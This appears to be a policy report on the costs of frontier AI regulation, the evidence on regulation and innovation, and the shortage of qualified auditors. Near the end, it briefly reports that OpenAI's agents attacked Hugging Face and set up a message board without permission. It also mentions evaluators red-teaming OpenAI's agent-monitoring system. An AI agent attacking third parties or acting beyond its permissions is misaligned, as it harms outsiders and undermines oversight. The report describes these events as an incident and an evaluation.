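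An opponent of the Act made the figures famous. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced the findings of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants light regulation. It warned that compliance for a high-risk system could cost a small or mid-sized firm up to €400,000. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) adds that the total excludes the cost of losing investors and entrepreneurs the Act might drive away.

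CEPS, the Brussels research institute that led the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that Mueller's total seems to apply the 17% to all spending on AI. The main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10% of all AI systems. CEPS also objected that the total doesn't account for the work companies already do. The original study's yearly estimates for the EU, including certification, add up to about €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025, a seventh of Mueller's figure.

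CEPS was right about the 17% but less convincing about the €400,000. It suggested that the critics had "probably" added two of the study's numbers together, but the study itself gives almost exactly that total. The main disagreement was over how many companies lack a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought counting the cost of such a system was misleading because most AI companies already had one.

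Researchers still repeat both figures, sometimes for things the study never examined. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives €400,000 as an estimate for some AI "systems and models". *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites both figures in arguing that software should do much of the compliance work. Automation may well make compliance cheaper, but the figures are a poor guide to what a frontier developer pays now. For a model that costs €2 billion to build, 17% would be €340 million, while the one itemized estimate for a model of that size is about €1.4 million.

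### Estimates for frontier models

That estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that favored stricter binding rules. The analysis estimated the added cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, which were tougher than those in the final Act. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the added costs were a team of five people for three months (€362,500), an outside evaluation (about €101,000), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The analysis assumed that each tenfold increase in compute would lengthen the team's work by a third.

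| Training compute | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are too low, because the investment includes the full price of the chips, as if the company would use them for only one model. For the largest model, the share would be about 0.6% if the company used the chips for ten models of that size. The Future Society also had to guess what outside evaluators would charge, since in 2023 academics and nonprofits did most of that work. It did not estimate the cost of delay, and it wrote before the EU had a code of practice for general-purpose models, so its figures don't show what following the code costs. But the conclusion has a wide margin for error,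 since compliance would still be only 1.4% of the investment in the largest model if it cost twenty times as much.

American officials have given no comparable figure for SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Department of Justice to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out a July 2025 draft of the bill. The committee did not estimate what developers would spend, though that draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. Its job was to examine the state's budget, so the lack of an estimate is not evidence that the cost to companies is small.

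AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* gives an unofficial estimate of the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act, made by an odd method. An analyst had leading language models read the original version of the act and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. At $200 an hour, that is between $214,000 and $562,000. AEI presents the estimate as a warning, but even the higher amount is less than 0.03% of Larch's revenue.

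Using AI models to estimate compliance time isn't reliable enough to settle much. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes an earlier trial on a California rule about risk assessments. The official estimate was 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok were 400 to 580 hours, and those from ChatGPT were 90 to 250. Without a company's time records, nobody can tell which was closest. AEI itself calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable".

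A dedicated regulator would cost far more than a disclosure law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) examined a proposed ballot measure that would create a commission to oversee certain frontier companies. It expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly from fees, assessments and penalties. If it cost $30 million a year and six companies split that equally, each would owe $5 million a year before spending anything on its own compliance. The office was uncertain whether companies would change their research or investment plans in response.

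An estimate of what the federal proposals would cost would depend mostly on guesses. Amodei's principles, for example, don't specify how many tests a developer must pass or how long the government may spend on them, and those two details would determine most of the cost.

### The same bill for a large company and a small one

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed regardless of a company's size. Testing whether a model helps people make viruses takes as many biologists whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, it takes 1% of a $1 billion budget and 50% of a $20 million one. The smaller company would have to give up half its research or close.

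The European estimates show a milder version of this. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the set-up and audit costs were fixed. A firm with 50 employees would then pay between €216,000 and €319,000 in the first year, about four fifths of what a firm twice its size would pay. Some of the small companies they interviewed said they might avoid making regulated products.

A threshold can spare companies compliance costs they can't afford, but how well it does so depends on what it measures. Under a revenue threshold of $500 million, like the one in the American state laws, a $10 million compliance cost is at most 2% of a covered company's revenue in the year used for the test. But a revenue test misses developers that sell nothing, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites Safe Superintelligence as an example. The original New York bill would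 have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. That test can cover developers without customers, and $10 million is less than a tenth of what any covered company has spent on training compute.

A threshold in operations gives no such guarantee, because computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run of 10^25 operations, the European threshold, costs $20 million today, and the price halves every two years. In four years the same run would cost $5 million. More small companies could then afford to cross the threshold, and a $10 million compliance bill would be twice what they had spent on training.

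Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more optimistic about compute thresholds. He argues that companies with enough compute for a frontier training run also have enough money to deal with regulators, and that only a few companies can manage such a run, once or twice a year. His argument holds while the threshold stays near the frontier, and he expected governments to raise it over time. He also conceded that his proposals would make less sense if algorithms improved significantly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends including a way to update thresholds, or to replace the measure itself if necessary.

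Raising the threshold protects small companies but leaves more models with dangerous abilities unregulated. A legislature could avoid that trade-off by keeping the threshold low and paying for small developers' tests. Participants in the European workshops mentioned that Singapore subsidizes testing for small firms, and suggested that small companies could share the cost of a quality management system. If the public paid $9 million of $10 million in compliance costs, the developer with a $20 million budget would spend 5% of its budget on compliance instead of half.

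### Whether large developers want rules that burden their rivals

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on the fact that the same compliance cost is a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose Larch has $2 billion in revenue, its smaller rival has $20 million, and a rule costs each of them $10 million. Larch would pay half a percent of its revenue and the rival would pay half. The rule could be a good investment for Larch because it might drive the rival out of business.

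The usual reply is that the rival wouldn't have to pay, which is mostly true under the current state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act is meant for small developers. The New York law also exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other developers' models isn't a frontier developer under the New York law. Most AI start-ups are in that position. A small company that trains a model above 10^26 operations has to produce a transparency report, which is far less than $10 million of work.

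The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations. This is only weak evidence about the leading labs' motives, since a trade group represents many companies with different interests.

The charge is stronger for mid-sized companies. A developer with $600 million in revenue is over the threshold, and $10 million is 1.7% of its revenue, compared with 0.02% for a developer with $50 billion. The smaller developer is also more likely to become a serious competitor, so a threshold that protects start-ups can still favor the leader.

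The kind of rule the large developers are asking for also matters. A testing requirement with a high fixed cost suits a company that already has a testing department. A cap on research compute would hold back the companies with the most compute, so it would be odd for them to seek one only to burden rivals, unless it also stopped those rivals from catching up. Checking a proposal for capture means comparing its cost to the third- or fourth-largest developer with its cost to the leader. The leader's enthusiasm is a reason to make this comparison carefully, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

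### Developers of open-weight models

Some reporting requirements are harder to meet for a developer that publishes its model's weights than for one that doesn't. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed regular reports from frontier developers. The reports would cover who owned and possessed a model's weights and how the developer protected them. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) objected that this could burden open-source projects disproportionately, because they don't fit traditional models of ownership. A company that keeps its weights on its own computers can easily provide this information, but a project with contributors in many countries might not know who should file the report, and anyone might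 possess the weights once they are published.

Testing may also take longer for an open developer. It can't take its weights back after release, so a careful regulator would want more of the testing finished beforehand. A project that gives its model away has no sales to cover the cost of that testing.

ITIF supports its objection with an argument but doesn't estimate the cost in dollars. The objection also matters less at the frontier, where developers of open models can be large companies. Meta, for example, can afford an audit whether or not it publishes its weights. The developers most at risk are small groups that adapt someone else's large open model. Their fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 threshold, and if regulators also counted the original developer's compute, a start-up that spent $50,000 adapting a very large model could become a frontier developer. It would have only the lighter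 duties in California and New York. Legislators could remove the doubt about whose compute counts by including only what a company has used itself.

If all open models were exempt, companies could claim the exemption while keeping important details of their models secret. Yew and colleagues warn of this risk under the EU's AI Act, which exempts some open-source work from parts of its rules. They expect high compliance costs to make such claims more tempting.

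### Differing state laws and federal override

A company that sells a model across the United States has to follow every state's law. The extra cost is probably small for now, because the California, New York and Illinois laws are very similar. Larch could write one safety framework for all three and report ordinary incidents within 72 hours everywhere, but it would still need lawyers to check the differences. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls some of New York's provisions a "marked departure" from California's.

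The cost would rise quickly if states began to require their own tests. Suppose ten states each demanded a separate $2 million evaluation of the same model. Larch would pay $20 million, when one evaluation accepted by all ten could have given them the same information. Worse, two states might impose requirements that no company could meet at once, for instance if one required companies to publish test details that the other required them to keep secret.

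Compliance cost is the main argument for a federal law that overrides the states. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wants any federal framework to be a single statute that preempts state laws. He considers a patchwork of state laws "costly, confusing, and self-defeating", and he thinks earlier digital technologies have shown this. A single law would help smaller covered companies most, since tracking fifty legislatures is another fixed cost.

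The case against override is that Congress might remove the states' rules without replacing them with anything as strong. If it had passed the ten-year moratorium it considered in 2025, the California, New York and Illinois laws would probably have no force today. States can also try things that Congress hasn't agreed on, as Illinois did with its yearly audits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favors letting states pioneer policies while they work toward harmonizing them, and describes harmonization as critical to reducing the burden on developers.

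One federal law wouldn't necessarily be cheaper either. If it required companies to pass government tests before release, it would cost Larch far more than three similar disclosure laws, especially if it delayed a launch. Companies that ask for a single standard usually ask for a mild one too, and legislators should treat these as separate requests.

States could save developers much of the money by accepting each other's audits and test results, without Congress overriding state law. If Congress does override the states, it could keep the saving without lowering the standard by replacing a state's requirement only where the federal law has an equivalent. Illinois attaches a similar condition to its audit rule.

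## Whether regulation reduces innovation

A rule can reduce innovation even if it costs little to follow, because investors may avoid the companies it covers and developers may drop products before anyone sees them. Most quantitative evidence comes from outside AI. Broad European rules on personal data and employment have probably reduced investment and invention, mainly among young or small firms. Studies in which rules seem to encourage innovation support the case for regulation less than its supporters often claim. None of this research covers anything like a law that applies to a handful of very rich companies.

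### Venture investment after a data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's law on personal data. Since May 2018 it has required companies to get informed consent before collecting people's data and to let them see, correct and erase it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after the law, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS (2021), the paper's publisher, the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% in the EU relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

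The companies most exposed to the law lost the most investment, which makes it more likely that the law was the cause. But measuring Europe's fall relative to America can exaggerate the damage. If each has 100 deals a month and the law moves 10 of Europe's to America, Europe has 90 and America has 110. Europe is then 18% behind, although it has lost only 10% of its deals and the world has lost none. The data also end less than a year after the law took effect, and the effect was already weaker in the second six months.

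Another weakness is that European investment might have slumped for reasons unrelated to the law. In a newer study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. They found a 19.2% relative decline in funding rounds with American investors but no European ones in Europe's data-heavy industries. A general slump in Europe couldn't produce this result, because it would affect both kinds of industry. European start-ups didn't necessarily raise 19% less, since local investors may have replaced some of the money. But American investors also led fewer rounds, and a lead investor usually brings advice and contacts as well as money.

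### The apps that disappeared

A drop in the number of deals matters to the public only if useful products are lost as a result. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues looked for such losses among 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. Over a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2%. The researchers estimated that this lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

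The estimate is so high partly because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Imagine 100 app ideas, of which 90 will earn nothing and 10 will earn €120,000 each. Developers can't tell them apart, so they expect each idea to earn €12,000 on average. If an app costs €11,000 to build, they build all 100. If a law raises the cost to €13,000, they build none, and the public loses the 10 hits along with the 90 failures. The law does less harm to existing apps, because the owner of a hit knows what it earns and keeps it running. The data fit this account, because the number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

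The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group. The GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes unaffected apps hard to find. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google probably removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and it then carried out the first mass removal of apps in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, where the law applied equally, had no comparable drop.

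The Oxford reply is convincing about the apps that left but less so about the new apps that never arrived. It suggests that Google had become better at rejecting copycat apps, but doesn't estimate how many Google rejected. Apple's store is also an imperfect comparison, because Apple charges developers $99 a year, so it had already lost many of the abandoned apps that a new law might push out.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. So the GDPR probably reduced the number of apps, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

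### French firms that stay below 50 employees

A size threshold gives researchers a better comparison, because firms just below it and just above it are otherwise similar. In France, a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and meet other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees.

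Firms that stay small might be less inventive for other reasons, so Aghion and his co-authors also tested what firms did when demand grew in the countries they exported to. Firms usually innovate more when their market grows, but those just below the threshold responded much less than others.

In an economic model fitted to these data, the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The drop near the threshold was measured, but the 5.7% is an estimate that depends on the model.

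The harm was limited to patents for small improvements. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to attempt an innovation big enough to justify the cost. But Aghion and colleagues note that an earlier study of multinational companies found the opposite effect, in which strict employment law reduced radical innovation but not small improvements. That AI rules would leave radical innovation unharmed is therefore not a safe assumption.

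A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under the American threshold would be the AI equivalent of a French firm with 49 employees. Current state laws give developers little reason to do this because complying costs so little. A long waiting period or a cap on research compute would give them a much stronger reason to stay under the threshold.

### Whether rules can encourage innovation

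In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules lead firms to make improvements that partly or even fully offset the cost of compliance. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis. In its weak version, rules increase innovation, and in its strong version they also make firms more productive. The OECD describes the evidence so far as inconclusive.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications on the strong version of the Porter hypothesis, which holds that environmental regulation can improve competitiveness. Positive effects were more likely in studies of countries or regions than in studies of firms or industries, but the most likely result at both levels was no statistically significant effect. Cohen and Tubb call their findings consistent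 with the strong version, which is a generous reading. The findings are better evidence that environmental rules seldom do obvious damage to competitiveness than that they improve it.

The weak version has more support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation. But if a carmaker moves 20 engineers from petrol engines to batteries, its green patents go up even if it produces no more inventions in total. Similarly, an AI safety law might produce better methods for testing models without increasing innovation overall, though legislators who mainly want better tests would still count that as a success.

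These studies are now cited in the debate about AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules to win an AI race, and that good rules often speed up innovation. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation", but he cites Cohen and Tubb, who covered 103 publications and mostly found no significant effect. He may have meant Zhang and colleagues, who covered 58 studies but whose finding concerns only green innovation.

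Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early data on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrency. In it, 57% said that clear regulation was the main thing that would help that market grow. Abiri's wider conclusion, that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, could still be right, but these two pieces of evidence don't support it.

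### Sandboxes, and how selection misleads

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a new product on a limited number of customers under a regulator's supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first one in 2015 for financial technology, and more than 50 countries have copied the idea.

Abiri says that firms in the British regulatory sandbox raised 15% more money and were 50% more likely to raise any. Both figures match the original study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020). The 50% is a relative increase, since the chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by only about 3 percentage points from an average of 6.1%.

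Abiri adds that firms which completed the sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, a figure he takes from a website's overview of European AI sandboxes. This comparison can be very misleading because the regulator doesn't pick firms at random. Suppose 300 start-ups apply and the regulator admits the 100 with the best products. Those 100 would have raised $3 million each anyway, and the other 200 raise $1 million each. Even if the sandbox has no effect, the firms that went through it will have raised three times as much on average as those that didn't. The British regulator accepted 118 of 375 applicants, chosen partly for how innovative their products were.

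Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later, since the regulator eventually chose all of them. Their main sample had 56 firms in five groups. A firm raised about 15% more, or roughly $700,000, in the two years after entering. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result. They still warn that entry was not random. For example, a firm that expected to be admitted might have put off raising money until it could tell investors it was in the sandbox.

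*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same sandbox and found less evidence that it helped firms. Firms in the sandbox did better than similar firms outside it, but no better after taking part than before. This suggests that the regulator chose good firms rather than improving them. However, the fundraising comparison included only 38 pairs of firms, so it could easily have missed an effect of 15%.

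Hellmann and colleagues found that after one start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered the same industry and raised more money. These start-ups may have learned from the first firm what the regulator would accept, or the regulator may have tended to admit firms from industries that were about to grow.

Even if the benefits are real, a sandbox is odd evidence for regulation, because it helps companies cope with existing rules. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms gained less from it if their chief executive had a background in financial law, presumably because those firms needed less help. That implies the ordinary rules were a barrier for other firms. The research supports giving small AI developers guidance and a place to test products, but it doesn't show that more rules would bring more investment.

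### How far these results apply to frontier AI

The GDPR studies report average effects across thousands of start-ups and millions of apps. A frontier AI law covers so few companies that one chief executive's decision could matter more than any average effect. The GDPR is a better guide to laws on the use of AI, which apply directly to many small businesses.

The leading developers' large budgets also protect them from the main problem described in the European studies: young firms struggle to raise money when rules make their future uncertain.

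Delays matter more for AI products because they go out of date so quickly. If a regulator takes six months longer to approve a drug that will sell for 12 years, the drug loses about 4% of its time on the market. A model that rivals will overtake in a year would lose half its time to the same delay. Studies of slower industries therefore probably understate how much a delay caused by regulation could hurt an AI developer.

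These studies may also overstate the loss to society, because they count lost products without subtracting the harm those products would have done to other people. Janßen and colleagues measured what app users lost but not the value of the privacy they gained. This omission matters more for frontier models. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster is an expected loss of $500 million. If a model with that risk would bring its developer and customers $300 million in benefits, society is better off without it, but a count of new products would still treat its cancellation as lost innovation.

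### Delayed and withheld AI products

China's rules for generative AI, announced in July 2023, require a security assessment before a model's public release. Abiri reports that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, according to Abiri, so the first companies to go through a new system may face delays that later ones avoid. Chinese officials also review content, so ERNIE Bot's six-month delay isn't a good estimate of how long a safety test would take.

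The United States has had delays too, but the 19-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the limited first release of GPT-5.6 came from improvised federal pressure, not from California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act. Anthropic later decided on its own to pause releases of new frontier models. Any count of delayed products has to separate delays required by law from those a company chose, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator when their engineers weren't ready to launch.

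Simply comparing investment or releases before and after SB 53 wouldn't show what the law did. The law took effect in January 2026 for all large developers at once, which leaves no similar group to compare them with. AI also began to speed up its own development that year, which could hide a modest loss of innovation. For example, if releases would have risen by 40% without the law but rose by 30% with it, the comparison would show only the increase.

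The effects of the EU's duties are easier to study because a company can release the same model in different places on different days. If a model reaches American customers in March and European ones in June, it was ready by March. The gap doesn't prove that the AI Act caused the delay, since the GDPR and other European laws also apply. But if models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations arrive later in Europe and smaller models from the same companies don't, that would suggest the Act is responsible.

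Threats to relocate are much weaker evidence. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU, but its products are still on sale there. A developer also can't escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters if it keeps selling to Europeans.

Light regulation doesn't guarantee that companies will stay. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain's "pro-innovation" strategy, which left AI to existing regulators and avoided rules on frontier development. Yet in a Tech Nation survey cited by Abiri, 43% of British founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Tech Nation pointed to shortages of capital and skilled staff. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and restrictive immigration and labor laws.

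### Products nobody sees, and customers who wait

A Cato Institute paper on state and local AI laws argues against early rules because of their opportunity cost, the value of what people give up when they choose one thing over another. In the short run, this includes the expense of administering the rules and the output lost to them. In the long run, it includes inventions that never appear, a loss that goes unnoticed because nobody knows what they would have been. The paper says this is especially serious for AI because, like electricity, it can improve many other industries.

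If AI's value to the economy is growing by $100 billion a year, a rule that permanently sets AI back by 30 days makes that value about $8 billion a year lower than it would have been. That loss is hundreds of times what the covered companies would pay for audits and paperwork. The paper's main example of a harmful rule is a Colorado law that requires both developers and users of AI to look for possible harms in advance. The state's governor worried that it would deter the industry.

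The same argument is much weaker against a law like SB 53, which doesn't delay anything or impose requirements on the users of AI. Inventions that never appear are also easier to study than the paper implies. Janßen and colleagues measured the drop in popular new apps, and researchers could do the same for AI products. Waiting to regulate could also reduce innovation, because a serious AI accident could lead to much harsher rules or frighten away customers for years.

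Abiri argues the opposite, that clear rules speed up adoption. A hospital may hesitate to buy an AI system if nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes, and a recognized safety standard could settle that. Some evidence supports this indirectly. The British sandbox helped most with foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm and so gain most from a regulator's opinion of it. INFORMS also lists confusion about how to comply among the likely reasons that the GDPR reduced investment.

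Abiri's best example is the US Food and Drug Administration. Its median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade after 2012, following laws that let it charge companies fees and commit to review deadlines. This shows that a regulator with good funding and deadlines works faster than one without them, but not that drugs reach patients sooner than they would with no review.

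The two sides agree on more than they seem to. The Cato paper recommends sandboxes and praises a Utah law for explaining how existing rules apply to AI. They disagree about whether customers are holding back mainly because they fear the technology or because the rules get in the way. The main reason probably varies by industry. A bank or hospital that answers to a regulator for its mistakes may want official standards before it buys, while a games studio may see them only as a delay.

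### Signs that a rule costs too much

Legislators can decide in advance what would count as evidence of excessive cost. Each of the signs below could also have an innocent explanation.

| What to look for | What else might explain it |
|---|---|
| The same model reaches customers later where the rule applies, and the gap doesn't shrink after the first year | Other laws, or weaker demand in that market |
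| Training runs cluster just below the compute threshold | A shortage of chips, or coincidence among a few developers |
| Mid-sized developers close or sell themselves soon after the rule starts to cover them, while slightly smaller ones survive | The rising cost of training |
| Businesses keep using an old model because a better one is waiting for approval | Their own caution about new software |
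| Reviews take months and rarely change a model or its safeguards | Developers fix problems before they submit a model |

To use these signs, officials need figures from before the rule starts, such as release dates in each market and the size of training runs. These figures are hard to reconstruct afterwards.

They also need to compare the cost with what the rule achieves. Suppose reviews delay 20 models a year by a month each, and each delay costs the developer and its customers $50 million. The reviews then cost $1 billion a year. They are worth it if they reduce the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. A reduction of that size would be hard to believe if, over several years, reviewers found no danger that developers had missed and developers fixed nothing in anticipation of a review.

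## The technical jobs that regulation creates

Laws that require outside tests and audits would create a few dozen to a few hundred specialist jobs outside the AI companies. That is a tiny number in a national labor market, but the jobs are very hard to fill. If qualified testers don't exist when a law takes effect, developers will either wait for them or use poor ones.

### Which duty calls for which job

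| Job | Duty that calls for it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluator | Testing under the EU's AI Act; regular outside evaluations in the Massachusetts bill | Tries to make a model show dangerous abilities or misbehave |
| Security engineer | The EU duty to protect models against theft; security promises in California frameworks | Protects weights and internal computer systems |
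| Incident investigator | Deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days for reporting incidents | Reconstructs what a model or an intruder did |
| Internal safety staff | The duty to write and follow a safety framework; the White House accord | Assess risks and check that colleagues keep the company's promises |
| Auditor | The yearly audit in Illinois | Compares the company's records with its promises |
| Government inspector | New York's new office; the European Commission's powers to fine and recall | Reads companies' reports and demands more evidence |
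| Standards writer | New York's power to make rules; the accord's minimum standards | Turns a phrase like "adequate security" into something people can check |

Some of these jobs would exist without any law. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees toward safety and security without a law requiring it, and the nonprofit evaluator METR works inside AI companies at their invitation. Counting all the new safety jobs that appear after a law passes would therefore overstate the law's effect.

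Incident investigators can need an unusual mix of skills. METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes working inside a frontier developer for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues. Applicants must have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish and understand how developers train frontier models. Few people have both qualifications, because AI agents have only recently begun to cause such incidents.

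The amount of evidence is also unusual. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents had also left 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up without permission. In New York, Larch, the invented developer from earlier sections, would have 72 hours to report an incident like that, so it couldn't wait until something went wrong to start recruiting.

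### Too few people with the right skills

Bills increasingly rely on independent verification organizations to check developers. These outside bodies audit a company's safety practices or test its models. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there aren't enough qualified people to staff them for rules as demanding as those in the Massachusetts bill. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills needed, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called ongoing audits "a really intensive ask" but not an insurmountable one.

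Illinois has already passed its audit requirement. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a 2026 Chicago Tribune column, criticized the statute for describing a profession that does not exist.

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, not counting its leaders and policy staff. Anthropic is moving more than three times as many employees into its own safety and security work.

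Low pay doesn't explain the shortage. METR offers $402,048 to $578,583 a year for the incident investigator, $286,000 to $503,000 for someone to run model evaluations, and $328,000 to $579,000 for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security*. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs. METR can afford these salaries for now because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* in August.

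However, lab employees often get shares on top of their base salary, and those shares could be worth far more than the salary if the company goes public. An evaluator can't accept shares in a company they are supposed to judge.

Governments have less money to offer technical staff. Under a draft of SB 53, California expected to need $2 million a year for eight staff, which would allow at most $250,000 per person, with nothing left for offices or computers. METR's lowest salary for an evaluator is higher than that, so states will probably have to rely on outsiders for the most technical work.

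The shortage is worse if an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, as Maurice Chiodo argues. Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a role without a counterpart can't be audited. If Larch has one group that gathers training data, another that designs rewards for the model and a third that runs the chips, the auditors would need a specialist in each area.

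Not every check needs to meet this demanding standard. A biologist can test whether a finished model helps with viruses without knowing how Larch schedules its chips. But someone confirming that Larch has slowed its research needs to understand the scheduling, because Larch could use it to hide the work. Most people who understand this learned it at a frontier developer, so meeting Chiodo's standard means hiring from the companies under audit or their rivals.

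### How many people the work would take

Suppose a law covers six developers, as many as have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. Each developer undergoes four exercises a year, and each exercise takes twelve people two months. The work comes to

6 developers × 4 exercises × 12 people × 2/12 of a year = 48 person-years

This is nearly twice the number of technical staff on METR's list. If Massachusetts-style evaluations took place three times a year instead of four, the total would be 36 person-years, plus the yearly audits.

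The assumption about team size matters most. Apollo Research, another AI safety evaluator, has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months, the same as assumed for each of these exercises. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. If all 24 exercises were that small, they would take less than three person-years. Both projects count as outside evaluation, so a law that requires "an evaluation" without specifying how thorough it must be could create about 3 jobs or as many as 48.

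The number of models matters too, since a developer may have several that need testing.

| Assumption | Person-years |
|---|---|
| One model per developer | 48 |
| Three models per developer, with half a team for each extra model | 96 |
| Three models per developer, with a full team for each | 144 |
| The same, if evaluators spend only half their time on exercises | 288 |

Sharing work between models from the same training run is plausible, but less so when the models differ in design or in how the company uses them. Spending half the year away from exercises is also plausible, since METR expects its investigators to practice, build tools, write up results and help with hiring between visits.

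Timing can raise the number further. If the exercises were spread evenly over the year, 48 people would be working on a typical day in the one-model case. If all six developers finished a model in the same two months, they would need 72 people at once, and a developer late in the queue might have to delay its release.

Salaries are a small part of the problem. If 48 evaluators each earned about $395,000 a year, the middle of METR's range, their salaries would total $19 million, or about $3 million per developer.

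AI could reduce the number of people needed, though it is hard to say by how much. According to Hall and Thompson, METR's team spent about $400,000 using AI to read the Hugging Face evidence, and then had to worry about whether one AI's report on another could be trusted. Checking took up some of the time that people saved on reading.

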